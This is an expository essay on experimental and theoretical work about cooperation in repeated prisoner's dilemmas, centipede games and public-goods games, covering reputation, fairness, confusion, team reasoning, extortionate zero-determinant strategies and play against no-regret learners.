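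The strangers' behaviour is harder for the model to explain. Fewer than 30% were cooperating by the end, but Andreoni and Miller found that cooperation did not deteriorate even after 200 single rounds. Reputation can't be the reason, because it gained these players nothing with their next partner. Andreoni and Miller inferred that a significant number of people really are altruistic, and that the reputations players build in longer matches are "well-deserved".

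Colin's doubt about Rose may therefore be accurate. An advisor with good data might even tell him that he had underestimated the chance that she was committed.

A later test went against the model. As Embrey and colleagues describe it, Caleb Cox and colleagues (2015) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first in each round. A rational first mover can sustain cooperation in this game only if she is unsure what type of player the second mover is. The researchers tried to remove this uncertainty by showing first movers how their partners had played in an earlier experiment. The standard reputation argument implies that cooperation should then fall, but it rose.

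Cox and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation. Players decide in advance how long to play tit-for-tat before they switch to constant defection, based on a naive guess about their partner's strategy. They don't think about how the partner is reasoning about them, and recorded discussions within teams suggest the same. An advisor could still recommend cooperation to such players, but the reason would be how their partners play, whether or not anyone was building a reputation.

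### Counting the committed cooperators

Cooper and colleagues compared how University of Iowa students played in single rounds and ten-round matches to see whether altruism or reputation could explain cooperation in both. Each player earned 800 points if both cooperated and 350 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 1,000 and the cooperator earned nothing. Each point added a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning a dollar.

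In one treatment, 40 people played 20 single rounds, each with a new partner. The researchers arranged the pairings so that a player's choice could not affect the behaviour of anyone they met later. People cooperated 38% of the time in the first ten rounds and 22% in the last ten. Cooper and colleagues classified anyone who cooperated more than half the time as an altruist. Five of the 40 players (12.5%) met that test in the last ten rounds, and only one of them cooperated every time. Most cooperation therefore came from people who sometimes defected, which suggests that any altruists among them cooperate only when they expect their partner to do the same.

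In the other treatment, 30 people played ten single rounds and then two ten-round matches. Cooperation averaged 52% in the first match and 57% in the second. It stayed above 50% through round 9, and 14 of the 60 choices in round 10 were still cooperative.

In the reputation equilibrium that Cooper and colleagues tested, nobody cooperates after a defection and no rational player cooperates in round 10, the last round. Only three of the 30 pairs fitted this pattern. When the researchers allowed for real altruists who might cooperate in that round, the share rose to about 30%, still leaving most pairs unexplained.

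There also seem to have been too few altruists to justify cooperating for so long. With these payoffs, a rational player should cooperate for certain through round 9 only if there is at least a 31% chance that the partner is committed, well above the 12.5% estimated from single rounds. But that estimate may be too low for longer matches, where people who place less value on cooperating may also do it. By Cooper and colleagues' figures, a player would have to value the act of cooperating at about 317 points to cooperate in a single round, but anyone who valued it at more than 200 might cooperate in a longer match.

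They also compared the average rate of cooperation with a prediction from the model. The predicted rate starts at almost 70% and falls below 10% by round 5, whereas real players kept cooperating far longer. But this comparison uses an unfavorable version of the model. It has rational players choosing at random from round 1, which by the paper's own equations implies a starting doubt of less than 1%. If the starting doubt is 12.5%, the same equations allow an equilibrium in which rational players cooperate for certain through round 6. That version doesn't match the experiment either. It predicts that everyone cooperates in the early rounds and only about a quarter still do in round 8, whereas actual cooperation started lower and lasted longer.

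Cooper and colleagues concluded that neither reputation nor altruism alone could explain the results. They suggested that adding mistakes to the model might help explain them, but warned that mistakes could also undermine the model. A rational player cooperates early partly because the partner will punish a defection, but a partner who thinks the defection may have been a mistake may not punish it.

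### A few altruists in the centipede game

McKelvey and Palfrey explained passing in the centipede game in a similar way. In their model, a small share of players are altruists who pass, which gives selfish players a reason to imitate them. According to Engineering & Science, imitating an altruist can work even on a selfish opponent, who may pass the pot back once in the hope of exploiting the supposed altruist on the next turn.

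McKelvey and Palfrey estimated that about 5% of their players were altruists, according to Cooper and colleagues. In the Caltech game with Rita and Bruce, that share is enough to reverse the textbook advice for turn 1. Rita gains on average by passing on that turn if the chance that Bruce will also pass is greater than one in seven, and the same threshold applies to whoever moves on turns 2 and 3.

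Suppose each player thinks there is a 5% chance that the other is an altruist who always passes. In equilibrium, a selfish Bruce passes on turn 2 about 32% of the time, so the overall chance that Bruce passes is 35%. That is far more than the one in seven Rita needs to make passing worthwhile, so even if she is selfish and perfectly rational, she always passes on turn 1. Passing earns her 69 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for taking at once. If Bruce passes too, her belief that he is an altruist rises from 5% to exactly one in seven. This makes her indifferent between taking and passing, and in equilibrium she usually takes. She would make the same first move with any share of altruists above about 2%.

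If players make no errors, this calculation implies that no first player would take immediately, but 7% did in the four-move experiments. McKelvey and Palfrey's model also includes random errors. EconPort notes that these could be slips or players experimenting with different strategies.

Some of the passing may also be error. In *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey (1996) kept the total amount of money fixed, so passing could not make the two players better off together. The only equilibrium outcome was also the fair one, yet players often failed to reach it. A small share of altruists could explain passing when the pot grows, but explains it poorly when the pot is fixed. Advice that prevented such errors would still have Rita pass on turn 1 of the growing game, because Bruce might be an altruist.

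### Which kind of irrationality?

The reputation model's results depend heavily on which strategy the committed player follows. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that a tiny chance of irrationality can support almost any outcome in a long enough match, if the theorist is free to choose the type of irrationality. In the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, these outcomes include every feasible pair of average payoffs in which both players get more than 3 points per round.

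For example, suppose the irrational types of both players follow a pattern in which Colin always cooperates and Rose defects in every third round. If either breaks the pattern, both defect for the rest of the match. Rose averages 5.67 points per round and Colin 3.67. Colin is exploited, but he prefers 3.67 to the 3 he would get from mutual defection. If the match is long enough, a small chance that each player is of this type gives the rational versions of Rose and Colin a reason to follow the pattern until near the end.

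This weakens the model as an explanation of cooperation, since a different choice of type would have explained exploitation equally well. The type also affects how many rounds the argument needs. If each player has a 10% chance of being an irrational type that responds to a single defection by defecting forever, Fudenberg and Maskin's proof gives an equilibrium in which both players cooperate as long as more than 29 rounds remain. The corresponding figure for tit-for-tat was 82, but it applies to every equilibrium rather than only one.

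Fudenberg and Maskin themselves reply to the objection that anyone willing to judge some kinds of irrationality more plausible than others can argue for or against an equilibrium by looking at the type it needs. Tit-for-tat is fairly plausible because it is simple and, as Kreps and colleagues point out, it won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournament of strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. The lopsided pattern seems less plausible because it requires two people to share a peculiar convention that favours one of them. An advisor could also use records of play to estimate how common each type is.

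The model's result requires committed players who respond to defection by defecting, as Cooper and colleagues note. If the only committed players cooperated no matter what, a rational player would have no reason to build a reputation with them, because they would never punish her for defecting.

Kreps and colleagues also considered a rational player who enjoys cooperating with someone who cooperates back. If each player thinks there is a small chance that the other has this preference, there is an equilibrium in which both cooperate until the last few rounds. But unlike in the tit-for-tat model, there are also equilibria without long-run cooperation. Even two players who were certain they both had this preference would cooperate only if each expected the other to.

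In this version the doubt also has to be mutual. If it is common knowledge that Rose is selfish, then Colin knows she will defect in the last round, so he will defect too, even if he would have enjoyed cooperating. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. So if everyone knew that a player was following a purely selfish advisor, that player would face defection from the start.

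## The view that people cooperate because they want to

On this view, many people who cooperate in a match of known length already know that defecting would earn them more points, but they prefer to be fair or to repay a partner who has cooperated. An advisor serving their goals would therefore have no mistake to correct.

In the reputation model, a few people who want to cooperate are enough, because selfish players imitate them. In this view, people who want to cooperate are the main explanation for cooperation, so it matters how many of them there are and whether they would still want to cooperate after hearing the advice.

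### What fairness does to the payoffs

With the standard payoffs, a player who would feel more than 2 points' worth of guilt about exploiting a cooperator does best by cooperating when the other player cooperates. If both players feel this way, mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium even in a single round. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because these players feel no guilt about defecting on a defector. The advisor therefore can't recommend a move without predicting what the other player will do.

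Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, made this kind of preference exact. In their model, people dislike unequal outcomes, and a player's satisfaction in a two-player game is

own payoff − α × (amount behind the other player) − β × (amount ahead of the other player)

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α, so players dislike having less than others at least as much as having more. They keep the assumption that players are rational.

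Defecting on a cooperator earns a player 7 points but puts her 6 points ahead, so it is worth 7 − 6β to her. This is less than the 5 points from mutual cooperation if β is greater than 1/3. That requirement is fairly modest, because cooperating with a cooperator gives up 2 points and closes a gap of 6. She would need a β above 1/2 to give a dollar to someone poorer, because the gift narrows the gap by only two dollars.

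Fehr and Schmidt estimated how common such people are from experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. They settled on a β of 0.6 for 40% of people, 0.25 for 30% and zero for the rest. Only those with a β of 0.6 would cooperate with a cooperator at the standard payoffs. Most of them also have an α of 1, which gives them the following values for a single round.

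| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5 | −5 |
| **Defect** | 3.4 | 3 |

A player with these values gains 1.6 by cooperating with a cooperator but loses 8 by cooperating with a defector, so she should cooperate only if she thinks the other player is more than five-sixths likely to cooperate. If at most 40% of strangers would ever cooperate, an exact advisor would tell her to defect on a stranger in a single round, even though she is among the most fair-minded people in the population.

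Cooperation is more promising in a ten-round match. Suppose her partner will either cooperate until she defects or always defect. If she cooperates until her partner defects, she gets 50 against the first kind of partner and 22 against the second, after subtracting for her dislike of being behind. If she always defects, she gets 30.4 and 30 respectively. She should therefore start by cooperating if the chance of a cooperative partner is above 29%. For a selfish player, the chance only has to be above one in nine, because he loses points when exploited but doesn't mind being behind.

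In round 10 she is back to needing five in six. A player who defects in the last round may therefore be a fair-minded person who suspects that her partner is about to defect, so the low rates of last-round cooperation in most experiments are weaker evidence of selfishness than they look. (Mao and colleagues did find some players who never defected first, even after long experience.)

The model also predicts that people will cooperate more when one player moves first and the other sees the choice before replying, because a fair-minded second mover no longer has to guess. Fehr and Schmidt cite two sets of experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than players who moved simultaneously. The model does worse when one person decides how much of a sum to give away. It predicts that everyone gives either half or nothing, but in one experiment about 60% of people gave something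 in between. Fehr and Schmidt could fix this with a more complicated formula, but the percentages above are best treated as a rough guide.

### Kindness or confusion?

People can make the same cooperative move out of fairness or because they have misunderstood the payoffs. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, tried to distinguish these two causes using a public-goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to larger groups.

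Players in groups of five each received 60 tokens per round. Each token a player kept earned that player one cent, and each token put into the common pool earned half a cent for every member of the group, including the giver. Giving a token therefore earned the group 2.5 cents but left the giver half a cent worse off than keeping it, so a selfish player should give nothing. The game lasted ten rounds, and Andreoni reshuffled the groups after every round so that nobody could profit from a reputation. This left kindness and confusion as the two main explanations for giving.

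Forty people played this ordinary version. Another 40 played the same game, but Andreoni paid them by how their earnings ranked within the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Giving nothing was still the best strategy, but the group could no longer gain from cooperating, because one player could rise in rank only if another fell. People who still gave were probably confused. A third group of 40 saw their rank but received ordinary payments, which let Andreoni separate the effect of knowing one's rank from the effect of being paid for it.

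In round 10, 55% of players in the ordinary game still contributed to the pool, compared with 35% of those who saw their rank but weren't paid by it and 7.5% of those who were paid by rank. Andreoni attributed the 7.5% to confusion and the 27.5-point gap between the two ranked groups to kindness. The remaining 20 points could be either, because seeing the ranking might have cleared up a misunderstanding or distracted people from helping each other.

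Over all ten rounds, he attributed 43% to 67% of cooperation to kindness and 33% to 57% to confusion. Confusion mattered much more at first, accounting for at least 81% of cooperation in round 1 and at least 14% in round 10. On these figures, an advisor who only explained the payoffs would have removed most of the cooperation in the first round, but between about one-seventh and half of it in the last.

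Some of Andreoni's choices probably led him to overestimate confusion. Payment by rank is harder to understand than ordinary payment. One player in the group paid by rank also gave away all his tokens late in the game to "give others a chance", which counts as an error under his method. Only two of the 40 players in each group failed a test of the incentives at the end.

Later experiments found more confusion. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, had people play with computers, which don't benefit from anyone's generosity. The players still divided into the same types as when people play with each other. Some were free-riders, who give nothing, and others were *conditional cooperators*, who give more when the rest of the group gives more. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about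 half of players count as conditional cooperators even when their partners are computers, and they are more likely than free-riders to misunderstand the game. The players had all answered control questions meant to ensure they understood the instructions.

This is a serious problem for treating conditional cooperation as a direct measure of fairness. But it doesn't show that everyone who matches a human partner is confused, since two groups can divide in the same proportions for different reasons. A prisoner's dilemma is also easier to understand than a public-goods game, because it has only two moves and four outcomes. The share of confused players is therefore probably lower in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, especially after the first few matches.

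Researchers also disagree about why giving declines over time. Andreoni noticed that confusion fell mainly in the first five rounds, while total cooperation fell mainly after that. He suggested that people who had come to understand the game tried being kind, then gave up when others didn't respond. Fehr and Schmidt's model fits this account, because a fair-minded player who expects others to give nothing will also give nothing. But Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, compared explanations across 237 public-goods games and favoured the view that players start out uncertain or mistaken and learn from their own earnings. An advisor could teach players from the start what they would otherwise learn this way, but it could replace the disappointment Andreoni describes only by warning them in advance that others wouldn't return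 their kindness.

### Cooperation in the last round

Andreoni's design excludes strategic cooperation, which is probably the most common kind in a repeated match. Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens (2012), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, measured it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first and chance decided when the game ended. Players chose what to do if the current round was the last and what to do if it wasn't. Someone who repaid cooperation only when the game would continue was protecting future earnings, while someone who also repaid it in the last round presumably wanted to cooperate, since there were no future earnings left to protect.

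Strategic cooperation was the more common kind. This limits how much of the cooperation in a long match the view can explain, since most people who cooperate in round 3 may intend to stop when it no longer benefits them. But this does not support the claim that good advice would end cooperation, because strategic cooperators already do what a calibrated advisor would recommend. The advice would change their behaviour only if their partners stopped reciprocating.

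Cooper and colleagues' estimate of 12.5% altruists in single rounds also suggests that only a minority of people cooperate for the sake of cooperating. Fehr and Schmidt's 40% is compatible with this, because most fair-minded players in their model should defect on a stranger, but that would mean caring about fairness often doesn't lead people to cooperate with strangers.

### Thinking as a team

Some researchers think that adding fairness to each player's payoffs misses how people reason. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose left or right. Both get 2 if they both choose left, 1 if they both choose right, and nothing if they choose differently. Almost everyone chooses left, but best-response reasoning can't explain why, because each player's best choice depends on what the other chooses.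 Making the players care about each other doesn't help, because their payoffs are already identical.

In *team reasoning*, a player asks what the two of them should do, then does her part. Here, they should obviously both choose left. Two fair-minded players in the prisoner's dilemma have a similar problem, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria for them, and a team reasoner would cooperate. An advisor that computes only individual best responses would not answer the team reasoner's question, which is what the two players should do together.

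Colman and colleagues tested the idea on 81 people, mostly students, in five abstract games. In one game, two players earned £8 each if both chose the collective option, but either could get £9 by switching, which would leave the other with £5. The only Nash equilibrium paid £6 each. Across the five games, between 53% and 86% of players chose the collective option, and more than three-quarters of those who did expected their partner to do the same. Given that expectation, they could have earned more by choosing something else.

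These players evidently turned down money, but the games don't show why. A player with a β above 1/4 would also prefer £8 each to £9 for themselves and £5 for the other player, so Fehr and Schmidt's model can explain the same choice without assuming that players reason as a team.

Graf Lambsdorff, Giamattei and colleagues (2018), in *Team reasoning*, found stronger evidence in the centipede game. They had 323 students in Germany each play one of three versions of a four-turn game once. In the ordinary version, the pot doubled with every pass. In the second, the prize was fixed at €160 for the player who ended the game by taking and €40 for the other, and each pass doubled the pair's chance of winning it. The third had the same chances and prizes but described the players as two footballers who could either shoot or pass the ball. The expected payments were the same in all three.

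Each player could pass at most twice. Second movers passed an average of 0.89 times in the ordinary game, 1.27 times in the version with a shared prize and 1.81 times in the football version. All the footballers passed on the first two turns, so the last figure means that 81% of second movers also passed on the fourth turn. Passing then cut their expected earnings from €64 to €32. The other player had no further choice to make, so doubt about the other player can't explain why they passed. The descriptions also still affected passing in general after the researchers allowed for what players expected their partners to do.

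The football story may have reminded players of a norm about sharing the ball, and Graf Lambsdorff and colleagues don't claim to have proved that team reasoning was responsible. But limited reasoning is a poor explanation, because players in every version had to answer comprehension questions correctly before starting.

Le Coq, Tremewan and Wagner (2013), in *Social Centipedes*, found some evidence against this view. They sorted 96 students into two groups according to whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, a method that had made people kinder to members of their own group in earlier experiments. If kindness causes passing, people should pass for longer with their own group. Instead, they tended to pass for longer with the other group, and earned an average of 58 points with it compared with 35 with their own. The difference in strategies was only weakly significant.

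Le Coq and colleagues attributed this to people's confidence in predicting their partner. In their six-turn game, as in the Caltech one, a selfish player should take on the first turn only if the chance that the partner will take on the next is greater than six in seven. People may feel surer of their predictions about someone who seems similar to themselves, and so be readier to act on a suspicion that the partner will take. If that is right, people were passing more out of uncertainty than affection, and an advisor with good data could reduce that uncertainty.

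### When advice changes what people want

An advisor can leave a player's goals alone only if describing the game doesn't change them, and the experiments above suggest that it might. When Andreoni showed players their rank without changing how he paid them, average contributions fell from 44% of the tokens to 23%. An advisor that reports how many points each move would gain or lose could similarly focus players' attention on their own earnings.

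Colman and colleagues found a similar effect of wording. In a story about raising money for charity, 59% of players chose the option with the highest joint payoff, compared with 23% in a story about a prize draw. That option cost the player £1 in both stories, and it benefited the partner more in the prize draw (£4, compared with £2 for the charity). The wording had this effect even though the researchers had told players that the stories were only there to help them understand the payoffs.

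Advice could also give people an excuse to defect. Suppose a player's guilt about betraying a cooperator is as bad for her as losing 3 points, which is enough to make her cooperate. If following a recommendation to defect makes her feel only half as responsible, the guilt falls to 1.5 points and she does better by defecting. The recommendation would then be correct, but only because she had received it.

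Economics courses offer a rough test, since they teach many people the case for defecting. Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames's *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?* (1981) reported that economics graduate students gave 20% of their money to a common pool, while other participants gave 49%. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan's *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993) found that economics majors defected in 60% of single-round prisoner's dilemmas and other students in 39%. Other students also cooperated more as they neared graduation, but economics majors showed no such trend. Frank and colleagues took this as a sign that the training itself had some effect.

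But selfish students may be more likely to choose economics. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, studied real donations by students at the University of Zurich, who decided every semester whether to pay into two funds for fellow students. The gap in giving between economics students and others already existed when they began their studies, and the courses did not widen it. This is better evidence about what causes the gap than a comparison of students who had already chosen different subjects, although giving to a university fund is quite different from playing a prisoner's dilemma.

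On balance, selection seems to explain more of the gap than training does. Knowing the argument for defecting doesn't make everyone follow it. Andreoni recruited his participants from intermediate economics classes, and more than half of those in the ordinary game were still giving in the last round. In Frank and colleagues' experiment, the difference between economists and other students almost disappeared when players could promise to cooperate, although nobody could enforce the promises.

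## The view that an optimising player exploits one who adapts

People learn from how others treat them, so an advisor can try to shape what the other player learns as well as predict what he will do. The most profitable advice against a learner may be to reward him just enough to keep him cooperating, while giving him less than he gives. The players would still cooperate much of the time, but the advised player would take most of the gains.

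The best-known strategies of this kind come from *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012). They apply to a prisoner's dilemma with no known last round, so they don't carry over directly to a match of known length.

### A stingier tit-for-tat

Suppose Rose and Colin play with the standard payoffs for so long that only their average payoff per round matters. Rose defects if Colin defected in the last round, and cooperates with probability 5/7 if he cooperated. This is tit-for-tat, except that she fails to return his cooperation two times in seven.

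With these payoffs, a player who cooperates instead of defecting always loses 2 points and gives the other player 4. When Colin cooperates, he loses 2 points now and gains 4 × 5/7, or about 2.86, on average in the next round, for a net gain of 6/7 of a point. Rose gains 4 points now and loses 2 × 5/7 on average in the next round, for a net gain of 18/7.

Each time Colin cooperates, he gains 6/7 of a point and Rose gains three times as much, so her surplus over the 3 points from mutual defection is always three times his. If he cooperates in half the rounds, he averages 24/7 and she averages 30/7. If he always cooperates, he averages 27/7 (about 3.86) and she averages 39/7 (about 5.57). Colin can't change the ratio with a longer memory or a cleverer pattern of moves, because the payoffs depend only on how many times he cooperates. Since he gains each time, his best response is to cooperate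 in every round.

### The general method

Rose is using a *memory-one strategy*, in which a player's chance of cooperating depends only on what happened in the last round. Four probabilities describe such a strategy, one for each of the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first. Rose's are (5/7, 0, 5/7, 0). Press and Dyson proved that some memory-one strategies force a linear relation between the two average payoffs:

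α × (Rose's average) + β × (Colin's average) + γ = 0

Rose chooses the three constants, within limits, and nothing Colin does can break the relation. To get a surplus three times his, she chooses them so that (her average − 3) − 3 × (his average − 3) = 0.

We can give each round a value of 1 if Rose cooperates and 0 if she defects. The expected change in this value from one round to the next is her chance of cooperating next, minus 1 if she has just cooperated. Over a long match the changes must average zero, because the value always stays between 0 and 1. Rose can choose her chances of cooperating so that the expected change after each outcome is proportional to her surplus minus three times Colin's. That difference must then average zero too, so her average surplus is three times Colin's, as she wanted.

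| Last round | Her surplus | His surplus | Hers minus three times his | Divided by 14 | Her chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/7 | 5/7 |
| CD | −2 | 4 | −14 | −1 | 0 |
| DC | 4 | −2 | 10 | 5/7 | 5/7 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest divisor that works is 14, since a smaller one would require a negative probability after CD. Larger divisors give other strategies that enforce the same ratio. Press and Dyson called these *zero-determinant strategies* because their own proof makes a determinant equal zero. Those that give the player using them more than an equal share of the surplus are *extortionate*.

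With a multiple of 1, the same method can produce ordinary tit-for-tat. Rose can't demand an unlimited share. As the multiple grows, her best possible average approaches 6 and Colin's approaches 3, which leaves him almost no reason to cooperate.

She can also fix his average payoff independently of her own. If she cooperates with probability 3/4 after he cooperates and 1/4 after he defects, he averages exactly 4 however he plays. But Press and Dyson showed that no strategy in this family lets her fix her own average.

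### When refusing makes sense

Press and Dyson expected that if Colin only adjusts his strategy to raise his own score, without considering how Rose chooses hers, he should drift toward full cooperation. They simulated this with a player who improved his strategy in small steps against an extortioner who demanded a surplus five times his. He ended every run cooperating fully, although they didn't prove that this must always happen.

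If Colin realises that Rose could change her strategy, he has a reason to withhold cooperation. Each time he does, he loses 6/7 of a point and she loses 18/7, and she may respond by demanding less. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which Rose proposes a split that Colin can reject. But refusing is useless if she has fixed her strategy and stopped paying attention.

An advisor that took Rose's strategy as given would tell Colin to cooperate every time. This is his best response, but it also lets her exploit him the most. He might do better with an advisor that could convince Rose he would never accept less than an equal share.

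Rose's position is weaker in a match of known length. Suppose she defects in round 1 of a ten-round match and then follows her rule to the end. Colin does best by cooperating through round 9 and defecting in round 10. On average, he then earns about 37.7 points and she earns 53.1, more than the 50 she would get from full mutual cooperation. But her rule requires her to use round 10 to reward Colin's cooperation in round 9, when she has nothing to gain from doing so. If Colin expects her to defect in round 10 instead, the backward argument applies as usual.

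Extortion in such a match therefore works only if Colin believes that Rose might be bound by her rule, or if he learns from experience without reasoning ahead. The first case is a version of the reputation model in which the committed type is greedy. Fudenberg and Maskin's result already allowed for such types.

### People against extortioners

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 biology students each play 60 rounds against a computer program. The students didn't know how many rounds there would be or that their opponent was a program. Half faced an extortionate program. The others faced a generous one, whose payoff falls further below the mutual-cooperation payoff than its opponent's does. A student could expect to earn the most by always cooperating, whichever program they faced.

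The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs, compared with 67.7% against the generous ones. The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but less than the generous programs. The two extortionate programs averaged 19.2 and 20.8 euro cents per round, and the two generous programs averaged 23.5 and 23.7. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion refused to cooperate at all.

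Against the stronger extortioner, a student who cooperated 10% less lost about 1.1 cents per round, while the program lost about 2.9. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the reduced cooperation as costly punishment, and more than half of the participants said concern for equality had affected their decisions.

Habit might also explain much of this behaviour. Students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program cooperated and 22.0% of the time otherwise. Anyone who roughly copies the other player will cooperate less with a program that often defects, even without noticing that it is taking an unfair share. The difference matters for advice because an advisor could more easily talk Colin out of a habit that lowers his payoff than out of a wish to punish Rose.

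Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, changed the experiment by telling some players that their opponent was a computer and extending some games to 500 rounds. Their 256 students faced either the stronger extortionate program or the stronger generous one. Each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got nothing.

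Extortionate programs earned more than generous ones only when players had 500 rounds and knew they faced a computer. In that condition, the extortionate programs averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous ones 2.26. Half of the extortionate programs averaged more than 3, the payoff from unbroken mutual cooperation. Players' cooperation with them rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. When players didn't know they faced a computer, the generous programs earned more, even over 500 rounds. When players knew but had only 60 rounds, the two types earned about the same.

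The players who gave in had time to learn and less reason to take unfairness personally. When an advisor's recommendations reach the other player through a human client, that player would often have more reason to take unfairness personally. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would treat a human who follows a fixed strategy the same way they treat a computer.

### People as extortioners

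*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people also tried to extort each other without a program, but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts caused cooperation to break down.

Extortion is easier for someone with more power. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one version of the game let a more powerful player replace a co-player. Thirteen of these powerful players became extortioners and earned an average of 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 cents for the 16 who didn't. The extortioners' co-players earned 16.1 cents, 6 cents less than they would have earned with a powerful player who didn't extort. The threat of replacement gives a co-player a reason to give in, one that Rose can't create through her moves alone.

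Delegation may also encourage extortion. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports an experiment in which subgroups elected representatives to play for them. Voters favoured representatives who put their own subgroup first and left the others to make up any missing contributions. This is probably the closest experimental parallel to choosing a selfish advisor, although the representatives were people and the game involved reaching a common target.

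### Why generosity wins in a population

An extortioner does well against someone who gives in, but badly against another extortioner. If Rose and Colin both follow the (5/7, 0, 5/7, 0) rule, each returns only part of the other's cooperation, so they soon defect all the time.

A generous rule, by contrast, always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates two times in seven after a defection. The average payoffs in a long match are as follows.

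| Player's rule | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| **Extortionate** | 3 | 4.5 |
| **Generous** | 3.5 | 5 |

When the two rules meet, the extortionate one scores 4.5 and the generous one 3.5. But against either opponent, the generous rule earns more than the extortionate one would, so it does better in any large population of the two. If everyone plays everyone else, generous players earn more in groups of five or more. In groups of two or three, extortioners earn more, because a large share of their matches are against generous players.

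The biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found that this advantage is quite general. In evolving populations, successful strategies replace less successful ones, and Stewart and Plotkin showed that generous zero-determinant strategies can replace any uncooperative zero-determinant strategy in all but the smallest populations.

Extortioners could avoid harming each other if they recognised their own kind, but *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that this advantage would be short-lived, because opposing strategies would evolve to counteract the recognition. Theoretical work summarised by Hilbe and colleagues suggests that extortioners can succeed if they adopt new strategies more slowly than their co-players. An advisor that kept updating its recommendations might therefore destroy its client's advantage.

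How well other strategies do also depends on the population they play in. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in every setting.

### Teaching the other player

Extortion is one form of *strategic teaching*, which means accepting a lower payoff now to change what the other player learns. It resembles the reputation model, except that the learner only needs to respond to his experience, without suspecting that the teacher is committed to anything.

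Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002), in *Sophisticated experience-weighted attraction learning and strategic teaching in repeated games*, built a model with adaptive players, who respond only to their own past experience, and sophisticated players, who anticipate how the others learn. The model predicted behaviour better than one in which everyone was adaptive, and better than a version of the standard reputation model that allowed for mistakes.

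*Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) tested a similar model on 25,000 observations from eight-period games. The entry games have the same basic structure as Selten's chain-store problem. The teaching model again fitted only modestly better than an equilibrium model in which players make mistakes.

In *Rage Against the Machines*, Peter Duersch and colleagues had people play online against five learning algorithms without telling them how the algorithms worked. Players often tried strategic teaching, and they exploited every algorithm except imitation, including one that used best responses. An advisor can therefore compute a best response each time and still lose to a person who predicts its next move.

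Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, and one always picks the most profitable output given what its rival produced last time. If the rival produces a lot, this firm cuts production, so the rival can keep its output high and take most of the profit. An algorithm that copies whoever earned more is harder to exploit. In a prisoner's dilemma, you could defect against it once and earn 7 points, but it would then copy your defection.

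### Learners with no regrets

Computer scientists have worked out what an optimiser can gain from playing against a no-regret learner. A learner's *regret* is how much more he would have earned by playing the best single move in every round, if the other player's moves had stayed the same. A learner is *no-regret* if his average regret per round falls to zero as the game gets longer.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, compared the optimiser's earnings with the *Stackelberg value*. This is what she would get in a single round if she publicly committed to a move, or to a random mix of moves, and the learner then chose his best response. They proved that she can get arbitrarily close to this value per round against any no-regret learner, provided that none of his moves is dominated. (A dominated move is one he can always replace with another move,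 or a mix of others, without doing worse.)

The optimiser can sometimes get more. Many common algorithms are *mean-based*, which means they nearly always play the move that would have earned the most in total so far. Deng and colleagues gave the following example, in which the optimiser chooses the row and her payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, just above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
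| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The optimiser would like the learner to play Right while she plays Bottom, but if she commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, his best response is Middle.

She plays Top for the first half of the game against a mean-based learner, who learns to play Left. She then switches to Bottom, and Left soon falls behind. Middle is now his best move, but its record still includes the losses it would have made in the first half, so he plays Right almost until the end. This gives her 2 points in nearly every remaining round and an average of about 1 point per round over the whole game. The learner averages about 0, but no single move would have done noticeably better overall, so he has almost no regret.

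A learner can protect himself with a stricter standard called *no swap regret*. For each move he has used, he checks whether a different move would have done better across all the rounds where he played it. In the example, he would find that he should have replaced Right with Middle. Deng and colleagues proved that the optimiser can't average more than the Stackelberg value against such a learner. The same limit applies against any no-regret learner who has only two moves.

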